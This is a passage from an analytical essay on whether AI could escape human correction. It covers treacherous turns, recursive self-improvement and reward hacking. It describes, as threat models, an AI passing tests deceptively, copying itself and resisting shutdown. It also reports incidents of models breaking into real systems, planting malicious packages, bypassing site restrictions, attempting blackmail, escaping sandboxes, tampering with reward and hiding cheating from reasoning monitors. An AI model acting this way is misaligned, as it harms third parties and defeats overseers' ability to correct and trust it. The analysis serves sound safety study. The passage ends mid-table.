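The trend may not last, and METR usually requires the model to succeed only half the time. The tasks also have clear goals and seldom include an opponent, whereas making a billion dollars would mean dealing for years with rivals, regulators and employees who have plans of their own. Still, nothing in the trend suggests that AI will always need a person to give it the next instruction, and companies are trying hard to remove that need because customers will pay for an assistant that requires less supervision.

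### How better steering could defeat correction

To correct a technology, people have to notice a fault, stop the machine, find the cause and try a new version. An AI that was better than people at steering events could interfere at every stage. If it expected a test, it could behave well until the test was over. It could copy itself to computers its owners didn't know about, or become so useful to a hospital or a bank that nobody there would agree to switch it off. It could mislead the engineers who studied it, perhaps with help from other AI systems they relied on. People could try a new version only if they survived the failure and were still able to build one.

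An AI could behave like this without hating people or fearing death. Suppose it is trying to win a contract that a client will award on Friday. If its operators switch it off on Tuesday, it won't win, so plans that keep it running tend to work better than plans that don't. The same is true of almost any goal that takes time. An AI that put people's authority to switch it off above its other goals would be an exception, so premise 3 depends partly on whether training can reliably produce such an AI.

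Shapira compares AI's advantage over humans to humans' advantage over animals. Humans can cage tigers because they use methods that tigers cannot understand, and tigers will never band together to reverse this. He therefore doesn't think much depends on whether a particular attack would work. If an engineered plague left survivors in bunkers, the AI would try something else, and the humans' lead would shrink every day. This seems right about a long contest but is less convincing about the beginning, when humans could still cut off the AI's electricity, because tigers never had a comparable way to stop humans.

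Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. Companies can audit an AI system before they release it, monitor it in use, and give it access only to what its job requires. They recommend a similar approach to misuse. Email filters and secure browsers, for example, protect people from fraudulent emails better than restrictions on email-writing software do.

The AI Futures Project replies with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. In the joke, a good password is enough against everybody else, but if Mossad wants somebody's data, it will replace their phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. Governments with opponents like Mossad don't rely on passwords alone, and they work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal. The group thinks superintelligence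 would be such an opponent. But it agrees that control can work while AI is near the human level, and that this could give people time to find something better.

Mossad has money, staff and a country to operate from, whereas an AI in a data centre starts with none of these and would have to acquire them while people were watching. But people may simply hand them over. A company that gives an AI agent a bank account and a team to manage, for ordinary commercial reasons, also gives it some of what it would need to resist correction. Shapira expects AI's influence to spread well beyond the data centre, until AI systems are "effectively leading a bunch of humans".

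### Self-improvement as a loop

If AI improved only as fast as human researchers could improve it, people would have more time to strengthen their controls. Recursive self-improvement could eliminate that extra time. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for how it could happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

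*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, describes three ways AI could improve itself. AI could write better programs and design better chips for its successors. It could produce proofs, tools and solutions for its successors to learn from, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Or a group of AI systems could specialise, become more efficient, and use the resources this frees to enlarge the group. Weak forms of self-improvement, with people still involved, are arguably under way already.

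Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. In a simple model, AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles how much research it can do in a month. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes under seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress speeds up when the multiplier is below 2 and slows down when it is above 2.

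The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the slowdown is far more likely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of American drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling computer chip capacity every two years rose 18-fold. Thorstad says the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would remain if machines replaced human researchers.

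His example of chips is less discouraging than it looks. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so an 18-fold rise in research means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. In the simple model, the multiplier is therefore 1.14, well below 2, and progress would have accelerated if the chips had been able to do the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, because each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and programs become three times as efficient. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many digital researchers in little more than a year.

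But Thorstad also points out that if machines can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit, and the last tenth not at all, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. In AI research, experiments may be the slow part. A digital researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for a large model to finish training.

Estimates vary widely for how much researchers would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is about five times, the AI Futures Project's model suggests about eight times, and Anthropic's assessment implied something more like 40 times.

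Genewein and colleagues discuss these constraints among others, and possible ways round them:

| Constraint | How it could stall the loop | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Better systems need more chips and energy than companies can pay for | Income from AI; more efficient programs |
| Experiments | Researchers wait for training runs, and for factories to make new chips | Better hypotheses, so fewer experiments |
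| Real-world data | Good human text runs out, perhaps this decade, and physical tests take time | Simulations; data that AI generates |
| Harder ideas | Each advance takes more research than the last | Many more digital researchers |
| Evaluation | People cannot reliably score work that is better than their own | AI reviewers, if people can trust them |

They don't know whether any of these would stop progress or only slow it. Evaluation affects correction as well as speed. In one study they describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a faulty checker would get better at cheating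 it, and people might not notice if the work was too advanced for them to judge.

Thorstad's case is strongest against the claim he set out to refute, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he criticises, from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad rightly asks for very good evidence for such growth. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to the world's accelerating population growth, predicted that the population would become infinite in November 2026. That month has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

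But premise 2 does not require a thousandfold lead. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that research may still go "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge" even as ideas become harder to find. A small lead over the best human organisations might be enough to cross the threshold. If he is right about growth, people have longer to prepare, but they may still face the same problem.

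### How far the loop has got

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI self-improvement to continue without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in Interconnects, he argues that such an explosion requires a closed loop, larger gains in each round, and no loss of efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent these conditions from being met and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

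Agents are good at improving a single score, he says, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each added agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. People will also keep arguing about which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

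Much of this friction exists because people are in charge. Competition gives companies a reason to reduce it by letting AI choose the research projects, review the results and allocate the computing power. A company that did this would move faster, but it would give up the decisions through which people could most easily notice a problem and stop.

Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. Claude may also have taken over the easiest work first, so the increase doesn't show that the share will reach 100%.

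The share of the work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up the whole. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI may speed it up more than that by helping with the work that people still lead.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation that included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its previous pace without AI's help. The estimate of the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR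 included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

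This is good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and some evidence against Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress. It does not refute him, because he expects AI to do best on well-defined tasks. A doubling in pace also does not show that the next round will bring a larger gain. Anthropic's researchers have also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a clear improvement in something Lambert considers a human strength, though agreeing with researchers more often does not show that Claude can outdo them.

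The same investigation led METR to examine Anthropic's account of the risks. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that intelligence is poorly defined, especially when people compare species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but are far more powerful because of their knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in the same way.

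The AI Futures Project answers the point about definition with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. It applies the standard arguments against superintelligence to size and concludes that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One argument is that size is hard to define, since a snake might be 40 feet long but six inches wide, a hot-air balloon weighs hardly anything, and a person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still unmistakably larger than a human, and the AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would be just as unmistakably more intelligent.

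That is a fair reply about definitions, but it doesn't answer the point about power. A prisoner can be clever and still be unable to escape, so an argument that moves from high intelligence to loss of control also has to show how the AI would get the power to escape. The comparison with the size of a jumbo jet doesn't show this.

Shapira's notion of outcome steering partly avoids the objection because it is already about getting results in the world. The comparison with earlier tools is also limited, because a tool increases the power of whoever directs it, and Shapira is worried about AI that directs itself. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as AI that would perform no better with help from a large group of humans. Such an AI would still give people power, but only as long as it did what they wanted.

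They settled on a less demanding standard that is easier to imagine. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times faster. This standard is specific enough to debate, although nobody could run the test exactly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond people in fields where chance or human nature limits performance, such as forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limits to lie where humans happen to be. It compares assuming that today's champions have reached the limit to seeing somebody run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The best performer in a village usually loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. In 1980, professional pundits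 might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers have since found much better forecasters and better ways of combining their judgements.

The group concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve. Genewein and colleagues take a similar middle position on AI in general. They think it is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, because people can copy it exactly, run it faster and give it more memory. But they stress that it would not be all-powerful, since thinking can't speed up a chemical reaction or make a complex weather system predictable for long.

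Even if AI's abilities were limited in a few fields, that would do little to keep people in control. A general who forecasts no better than the enemy can still win with more troops and faster orders. An AI that only equalled the best humans, but could run as a million coordinated copies, might have similar advantages in numbers and speed.

### Many AIs under law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI may eventually surpass people but doubts that a single system would take over. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 and with Shapira in 2024. In his view, innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many firms, which copy and buy from one another, so no firm's AI is likely to get far ahead of all the others. He argues that AIs of similar strength would need law to settle their disputes, and would hesitate to rob humans because that would weaken the property rights they relied on.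 Hanson observes that pensioners own a great deal that they could not defend by force, yet younger people do not band together to take it.

Shapira doesn't think trade would protect people. He says an AI that cared only about reproducing itself could "build better stuff than it can get from trading with humans" and would not need to keep many humans alive to study them. Even if the first few superintelligences agreed on a peaceful order, he sees no reason they would include humans unless they already cared about them.

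Hanson's argument gives reason to think a takeover by one AI is less likely, especially if progress stays spread across many companies. It gives less reason to think people could still correct AI. Pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, but no AI expects to become human. A society can also have good law for its stronger members and still exclude the weaker ones, as when European settlers in the Americas had courts and enforceable contracts among themselves while taking land from the native population.

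There may also be fewer independent AIs than Hanson's argument requires. A few companies could each run millions of copies of one model, and copies with the same training may have very similar aims. Such copies would be less likely than rival firms to keep one another in check.

### How wide the threshold is

Premise 2 is better supported than premise 3. AI can work alone for longer and longer, it has begun to speed up its own development, and nobody has given a convincing reason why its abilities would stop at the human level. Lambert and Thorstad have good reasons to expect slower progress, but that would delay AI surpassing humans more than prevent it. If premise 2 turns out to be false, the most likely reason is that people will have decided to stop building more capable AI.

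The case for premise 3 rests mostly on reasoning and comparisons, because nobody has seen people try to correct a system that steers events better than they do. The outcome would depend on how large the AI's advantage was, how much people had already handed over to it, and whether it wanted to resist. Someone could be confident in premise 2 and still reasonably give premise 3 no more than a 50% chance of being true.

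AI would probably cross the threshold gradually, because people have several ways of correcting it and are unlikely to lose them all at once. They might become unable to judge an AI's research plans while they could still reject its finished products. They might be able to shut down one company's data centres but not the copies of a model that anyone can download. Correction would also become more disruptive during the transition. People can switch off an AI that runs a hospital's records, but the hospital has to be able to manage without it.

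How much warning people get depends on the order in which they lose their controls. If the ability to cut the power goes last, they could see the other controls failing and act in time. But if an AI first wins over the people who guard the switch, humans could lose that ability while their other controls still seemed to work. The zone might take decades to cross, or weeks if AI improved itself very quickly. Either way, it would have a definite end, because people who had lost every means of correcting AI could not regain any.

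## What good behaviour before the threshold shows about behaviour after it

Premise 4 is that AI built by present methods would not by default care about human survival. Nobody can test this on an AI that people can no longer correct, so the evidence has to come from systems that they can still switch off, and most of those behave well most of the time.

### Bostrom's story

Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines a future in which AI's good behaviour looks more reassuring every year. AI gradually takes over driving, factory work and some military tasks. Sometimes it fails badly, as when a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so companies build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter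 AI is safer AI, and the statistics support this. Those who still predict disaster have been wrong for years, and a large industry is counting on them being wrong again.

A research team then builds an AI with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. The smarter the AI gets, the better it behaves. After some final adjustments, the test results are as good as they could be, so the team lets the AI out, which dooms humanity.

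Bostrom argues that greater intelligence can make an AI safer while it is weak but more dangerous once it is strong. He calls this reversal a treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates until it is strong enough to prevail, then starts without warning to reshape the world according to its own values.

The story doesn't show that a treacherous turn is likely, only that the team's statistics, though accurate, can't rule one out. The trucks crashed because they lacked ability, so more ability made them safer. But no number of safe journeys could show what an AI would do once it was able to get something it wanted more.

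### Hidden aims and aims that come apart

A treacherous turn could happen in two ways. In the first, the AI has aims that people would object to, knows this, and hides them. Testers then learn little from its good behaviour, because a hostile AI has as much reason to pass a test as a friendly one. Bostrom adds that the AI might not care about its own survival. If it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals, it might malfunction so that they drew a false lesson from the failure and trusted the successor more.

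An AI could also behave well before the threshold and badly after it without deceiving anyone, at least at first. Suppose its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money. As it improves, it does all of these better, until it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has an option that nobody considered when training it.

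In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares uses human appetites as a real example. Our ancestors liked sweet and fatty foods, which led them to eat healthily in their surroundings. An observer might have concluded that they wanted to be healthy. Then people invented fast food and Oreos, and the same appetite began to make them ill. The observer could have got a hint of this earlier by watching what people did when they found a honeycomb.

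He makes a similar argument about birth control. Natural selection favours whoever passes on the most genes, and cleverer early humans presumably passed on more. This could have been because humans cared about reproducing, or because they cared about other things that happened to result in children. Either way, humans would have reproduced more successfully as they got smarter, so their success didn't show which explanation was right. The explanations differed only in what they predicted humans would do with advanced technology. If humans had cared about reproducing, people would now compete for places in sperm banks as they do for places at universities.

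Soares applies this to AI and concludes that its present helpfulness "is not evidence either way". His comparison illustrates well how aims can diverge, but it exaggerates how helpless developers are. They can give an AI artificial temptations, see what it does and train it again, whereas nobody could spot the honeycomb and adjust how natural selection worked. The comparison also offers some mild hope, since most people still want some children and still eat some vegetables. An AI whose concern for humans survived to that extent might leave them alive.

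An AI could do well in tests whether or not it is trustworthy. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky retells an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, based only on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run, or schemers, who want the money. The child can't easily tell them apart, and people may have the same trouble with AI that is cleverer than they are.

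### How much a clean record should count

Soares's claim that good behaviour is no evidence either way is true only if a misaligned system is certain to behave well. Imagine 200 systems, half of them misaligned, and assume that the aligned ones always behave well. If 95% of the misaligned systems also behave well, 195 of the 200 do so in total, and 95 of those are misaligned. Good behaviour then lowers the chance that a system is misaligned only from 50% to 49%. If 30% of the misaligned systems behave well, the total is 130, of which 30 are misaligned, and the chance falls to 23%.

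| How often a misaligned system looks clean | Chance of misalignment after one clean record | After five independent clean records |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 50% |
| 95% of the time | 49% | 44% |
| 30% of the time | 23% | 0.2% |

The disagreement therefore depends on how often misaligned systems misbehave before the threshold. If they usually do, a few years of good behaviour are very reassuring, but if they seldom do, even a long record of good behaviour provides little reassurance.

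The last column is also too generous to a real company, whose models share training methods and testers. Whatever let one misaligned model pass would probably let the next one pass too, so five clean records from the same company might be hardly stronger evidence than one.

A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable model, because a model that deceives well can hide faults that one unable to plan a deception would show. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Anthropic was right to check this, but the need to check also means that evidence of this kind will stop being useful at some point.

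A clean record also depends on how hard people have looked. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*, much of Anthropic's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe came from the model's similarity to earlier ones, which had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside computer systems during a test. Anthropic found out in August, after its first search had missed the incident. The break-in may not count as intentional misbehaviour, but nobody could assess it while the test transcript remained unread.

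### Danaher's objection

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God. Atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that some suffering looks pointless, such as that of a deer caught unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge whether suffering is pointless, because God might have reasons they can't understand. Danaher thinks Bostrom similarly blocks the step from "this AI seems safe" to "this AI is safe", because a clever enough deceiver might have done whatever the AI did in a test.

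Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. A believer who finds an injured child in the woods could not be sure that helping was right, since the child's pain might serve some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's view. If an AI could hide its abilities, a dangerous one might already exist, and he wonders whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might be one. He had earlier written on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that no amount of evidence seemed able to rule out a treacherous turn.

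Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't fully choose between them. Bostrom's idea may be absurd in this form, and people should go back to careful testing. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case people should worry more than he does and shut down AI research. Danaher sees one reason to favour the second conclusion, which is that believers can learn about God from the whole of creation, whereas engineers see an AI only in an artificial setting.

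The best reply is that good behaviour does count as evidence, though how much depends on the system. Watson had no means of planning a long deception, so the doubt Danaher imagines never applied to its good behaviour. Danaher suspected that Bostrom, who thinks in probabilities, would accept that a great deal of reassuring evidence should make a treacherous turn much less likely. Researchers can also look for evidence of an AI's aims in its internal workings.

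Bostrom expects a clever AI to anticipate inspection of its internal workings too, and to disguise its thinking. Danaher's objection then applies again. If someone explains away an AI's behaviour, its internal workings and everything else anybody could observe, no evidence can bear on their claim. People who fear a treacherous turn should therefore say in advance what would reassure them.

### Goertzel's objection

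Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, gives a reason to expect early slips. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes his 2016 argument that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". An AI with bad values would then reveal them before it was good at hiding them, a scenario known as a "sordid stumble". In terms of the table, Goertzel thinks the true figure is closer to 30% than to 95%.

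His argument works best for AI that has just begun to deceive, because such an AI would probably be bad at it for a while, as children are. Bostrom agrees that there may be a revealing moment when an AI first realises that it should deceive people, though he thinks it might be very short.

The argument works less well for a mature deceiver. A human liar has to remember many separate lies, but an AI that followed the single rule "do what the testers approve of" would have little to remember. It would need to know what people value, and AI learns this from its training data whether or not it comes to share those values. Soares mentions chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions. Asked what to say to somebody who shows signs of psychosis, they correctly answer that the person should get some sleep, but in actual conversations some have treated the user as the chosen one.

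Goertzel's argument also doesn't apply to an AI whose aims diverge from ours only later, because that AI has nothing to fake. The Alignment Forum entry adds that far more tasks reward an AI for being more capable than for having exactly the goals a human has. Training may therefore improve its abilities faster than its values.

### Fixes that appear to work

Karnofsky's story in Cold Takes is about the repairs that premise 1 relies on. It begins with AI that answers customers' questions. Some of these systems give false information or insult people, so companies train them to stop, and the problems become much rarer. Commentators celebrate that a company has to make its AI safe in order to sell it.

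In Karnofsky's story, later systems do scientific research and manage money. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others make profits by breaking into bank accounts. Companies again train them not to, and the number of incidents falls. But an AI that loses points whenever somebody catches it stealing could learn not to steal, or it could learn to steal only when nobody will find out. Either lesson would produce the same falling line on a chart of incidents. An enthusiast in the story extends that line and predicts that a large enough model will never cause an incident.

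He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while officials were catching his rivals with banned drugs. Years later, investigators concluded that Armstrong had run a very sophisticated doping operation.

Karnofsky thinks his argument is far from conclusive. He says training might work as intended and produce AI that does what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. His story also assumes that companies mostly train away the bad behaviour they catch and do little about its causes. Events in 2026 gave some evidence on whether that assumption is true.

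### Claude in real computer systems

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a practice system. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, later realised that it wasn't, and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It put a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's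 database, while it kept writing that all this was a simulation.

In July the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September its researchers had changed their minds after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, until that evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were recklessly determined to finish the task. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

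Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. The monitor treated the model's claims about a simulation as true and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

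Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a special code. The company considered the impact minimal and these cases much less serious than the break-ins. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

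These slips are evidence against one kind of treacherous turn and for the other. Suppose that before the incidents someone saw a 50% chance that a model was aligned, a 25% chance that it was hiding its aims, and a 25% chance that it cared too much about finishing tasks. An aligned model is unlikely to break in openly and recklessly, and so is one hiding its aims, because it would avoid drawing attention to itself. Say that each would do it 5% of the time, and the task-obsessed model 40% of the time. After seeing a break-in, this person should lower their estimate of the chance of hidden aims to 9% and raise that of task obsession to 73%. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how the same incident can reasonably make someone less worried about a secret plan and more worried about misalignment overall.

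### Training for high scores

Task obsession probably comes in part from how companies train AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, as when a program passes its tests by tampering with them. To study its effects, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model learned to pursue high scores even by harmful means. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with the program that calculated its reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic also tested models in a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. A model trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

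This supports Ishan's claim to Shapira at LessOnline that AI misbehaves when developers reward the wrong thing by mistake. This explanation is not very comforting, because such mistakes are hard to avoid. The company paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in over 10% of the tasks, and some faulty ones still got through afterwards.

Christiano thinks mistakes like this could be fatal. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI for high scores when people want help, and that AI is learning to game the grading. He has long argued that AI's rise would be gradual, which makes his warning striking.

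Christiano's worry is a modern version of Bostrom's story about the sponsor. An AI that wants high scores will be helpful as long as humans decide the scores and can tell good work from bad. If it could take over the grading, it would no longer need to help anybody. The model in the experiment with the 80 tasks did tamper with its own reward, which makes this easier to believe. But the researchers had to choose faulty tasks on purpose to produce such a model, and ordinary models behaved much better. Christiano's three-year estimate is a personal judgement that this experiment can't confirm.

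Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for cheating. If training penalises what the model writes there, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which this happened. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

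Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The experiment was small and not part of any product, but it shows that the process Karnofsky described can happen. It doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anybody, because a model can learn, without any plan, to leave out words that lower its score.

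### Whether the repairs are real

The events of 2026 fit two readings. The optimistic reading is that misaligned AI misbehaves while it is still fairly weak, and people notice and fix the cause. The pessimistic reading is that people fix the faults they can see, leaving those that AI conceals or has not had occasion to show.

Results from blackmail tests can be hard to interpret. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of some simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement or conflicting goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that Anthropic later attributed this partly to internet stories about evil AI in the training data and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog also reports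 substantial progress on the original tests, but its case studies involve other faults, including altered records and a hidden code change. These may be separate problems that the same methods can fix, or the models may have learned only that blackmail is forbidden.

Results on the break-ins are similarly mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. This is a big improvement, but the rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so the models had not been getting steadily safer. Attempts to escape from a sandbox declined more clearly, from 59% of runs for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. These tests also have a basic weakness, because the newer models did serious harm only after saying, correctly, that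 their surroundings were fake.

The best evidence for the optimistic reading is an improvement that nobody was aiming for. Before the incidents, the company had not closely tracked how often its models explained away inconvenient evidence. When researchers measured this retrospectively, they found that the newest models did it much less than most older ones. Developers could not have trained these models to look good on a test that did not yet exist, so the improvement probably reflects a real difference in the models. It may have come from repairing faulty tasks and adding exercises that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle.

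The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of those exercises and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. A developer can therefore leave an effective repair out of a public release because it makes the product slightly less usable.

The evidence fits a weaker claim better than it fits premise 4. Present methods don't reliably produce either AI that respects people's limits or AI that is indifferent to people, and deliberate training seems to make a difference. Someone could reasonably put the probability of premise 4 anywhere from about 25% to 75%, depending mostly on how far they expect that training to carry over to much more capable systems.

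Karnofsky calls this last difficulty the King Lear problem. Lear had to judge his daughters while he still had a kingdom to give away, and they were charming until they got it. Developers can build increasingly realistic tests and leave some out of training to check whether a lesson has generalised. But in every test they can safely run, they can still switch the AI off, and an AI that knows this is in a different situation from one that knows they no longer can.

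## The predicted curve of rising benefits followed by collapse

Shapira introduces the Icarus curve as an economic forecast, but he also uses it to describe how good life feels. The most natural way to draw it is to plot people's wellbeing, including income, health and convenience, against time. The curve rises until AI runs out of control, then drops almost vertically to below where it began. In the June livestream, Shapira described this as "a taste of heaven, and then we get hell".

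Benefits peak just before the collapse because AI's usefulness and danger both grow with its ability to get things done. The most helpful AI that people can still direct is just below the threshold where they no longer can, and the next improvement takes it across. Shapira therefore says there is no natural point at which it feels right to stop. He compares the curve to a graph of a turkey's life before Thanksgiving, which resembles Russell's chicken except that the turkey's life keeps getting better.

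If the horizontal axis showed AI's ability instead of time, the curve would show the level of ability at which the fall happens, but not when it happens. People who stopped building more capable AI would stay where they were on the curve.

### One branch of a forecast

Shapira gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2050, so the Icarus curve is only one of the outcomes he forecasts. Without a catastrophe by then, people might have stopped in time, superintelligence might arrive later, or it might have arrived and gone well.

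An average of the branches can look nothing like the curve. Suppose life in 2050 is four times as good as today if there is no collapse, and worth nothing if there is one. At even odds, the average is twice as good as today, so a chart of the average would show steady improvement. Shapira says that extrapolating the economic growth of the past two centuries would give the future a quadrillion times the value of the present. If success is worth that much, almost any chance of it makes the average rise, even though only one branch will happen. The average also hides how sudden a collapse would be, because its date is uncertain and averaging over the possible dates makes the drop look gradual.

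### Rival curves

Other forecasts agree with the Icarus curve about the next few years but require at least one of the argument's premises to be different.

| Shape | What would have to be different |
|---|---|
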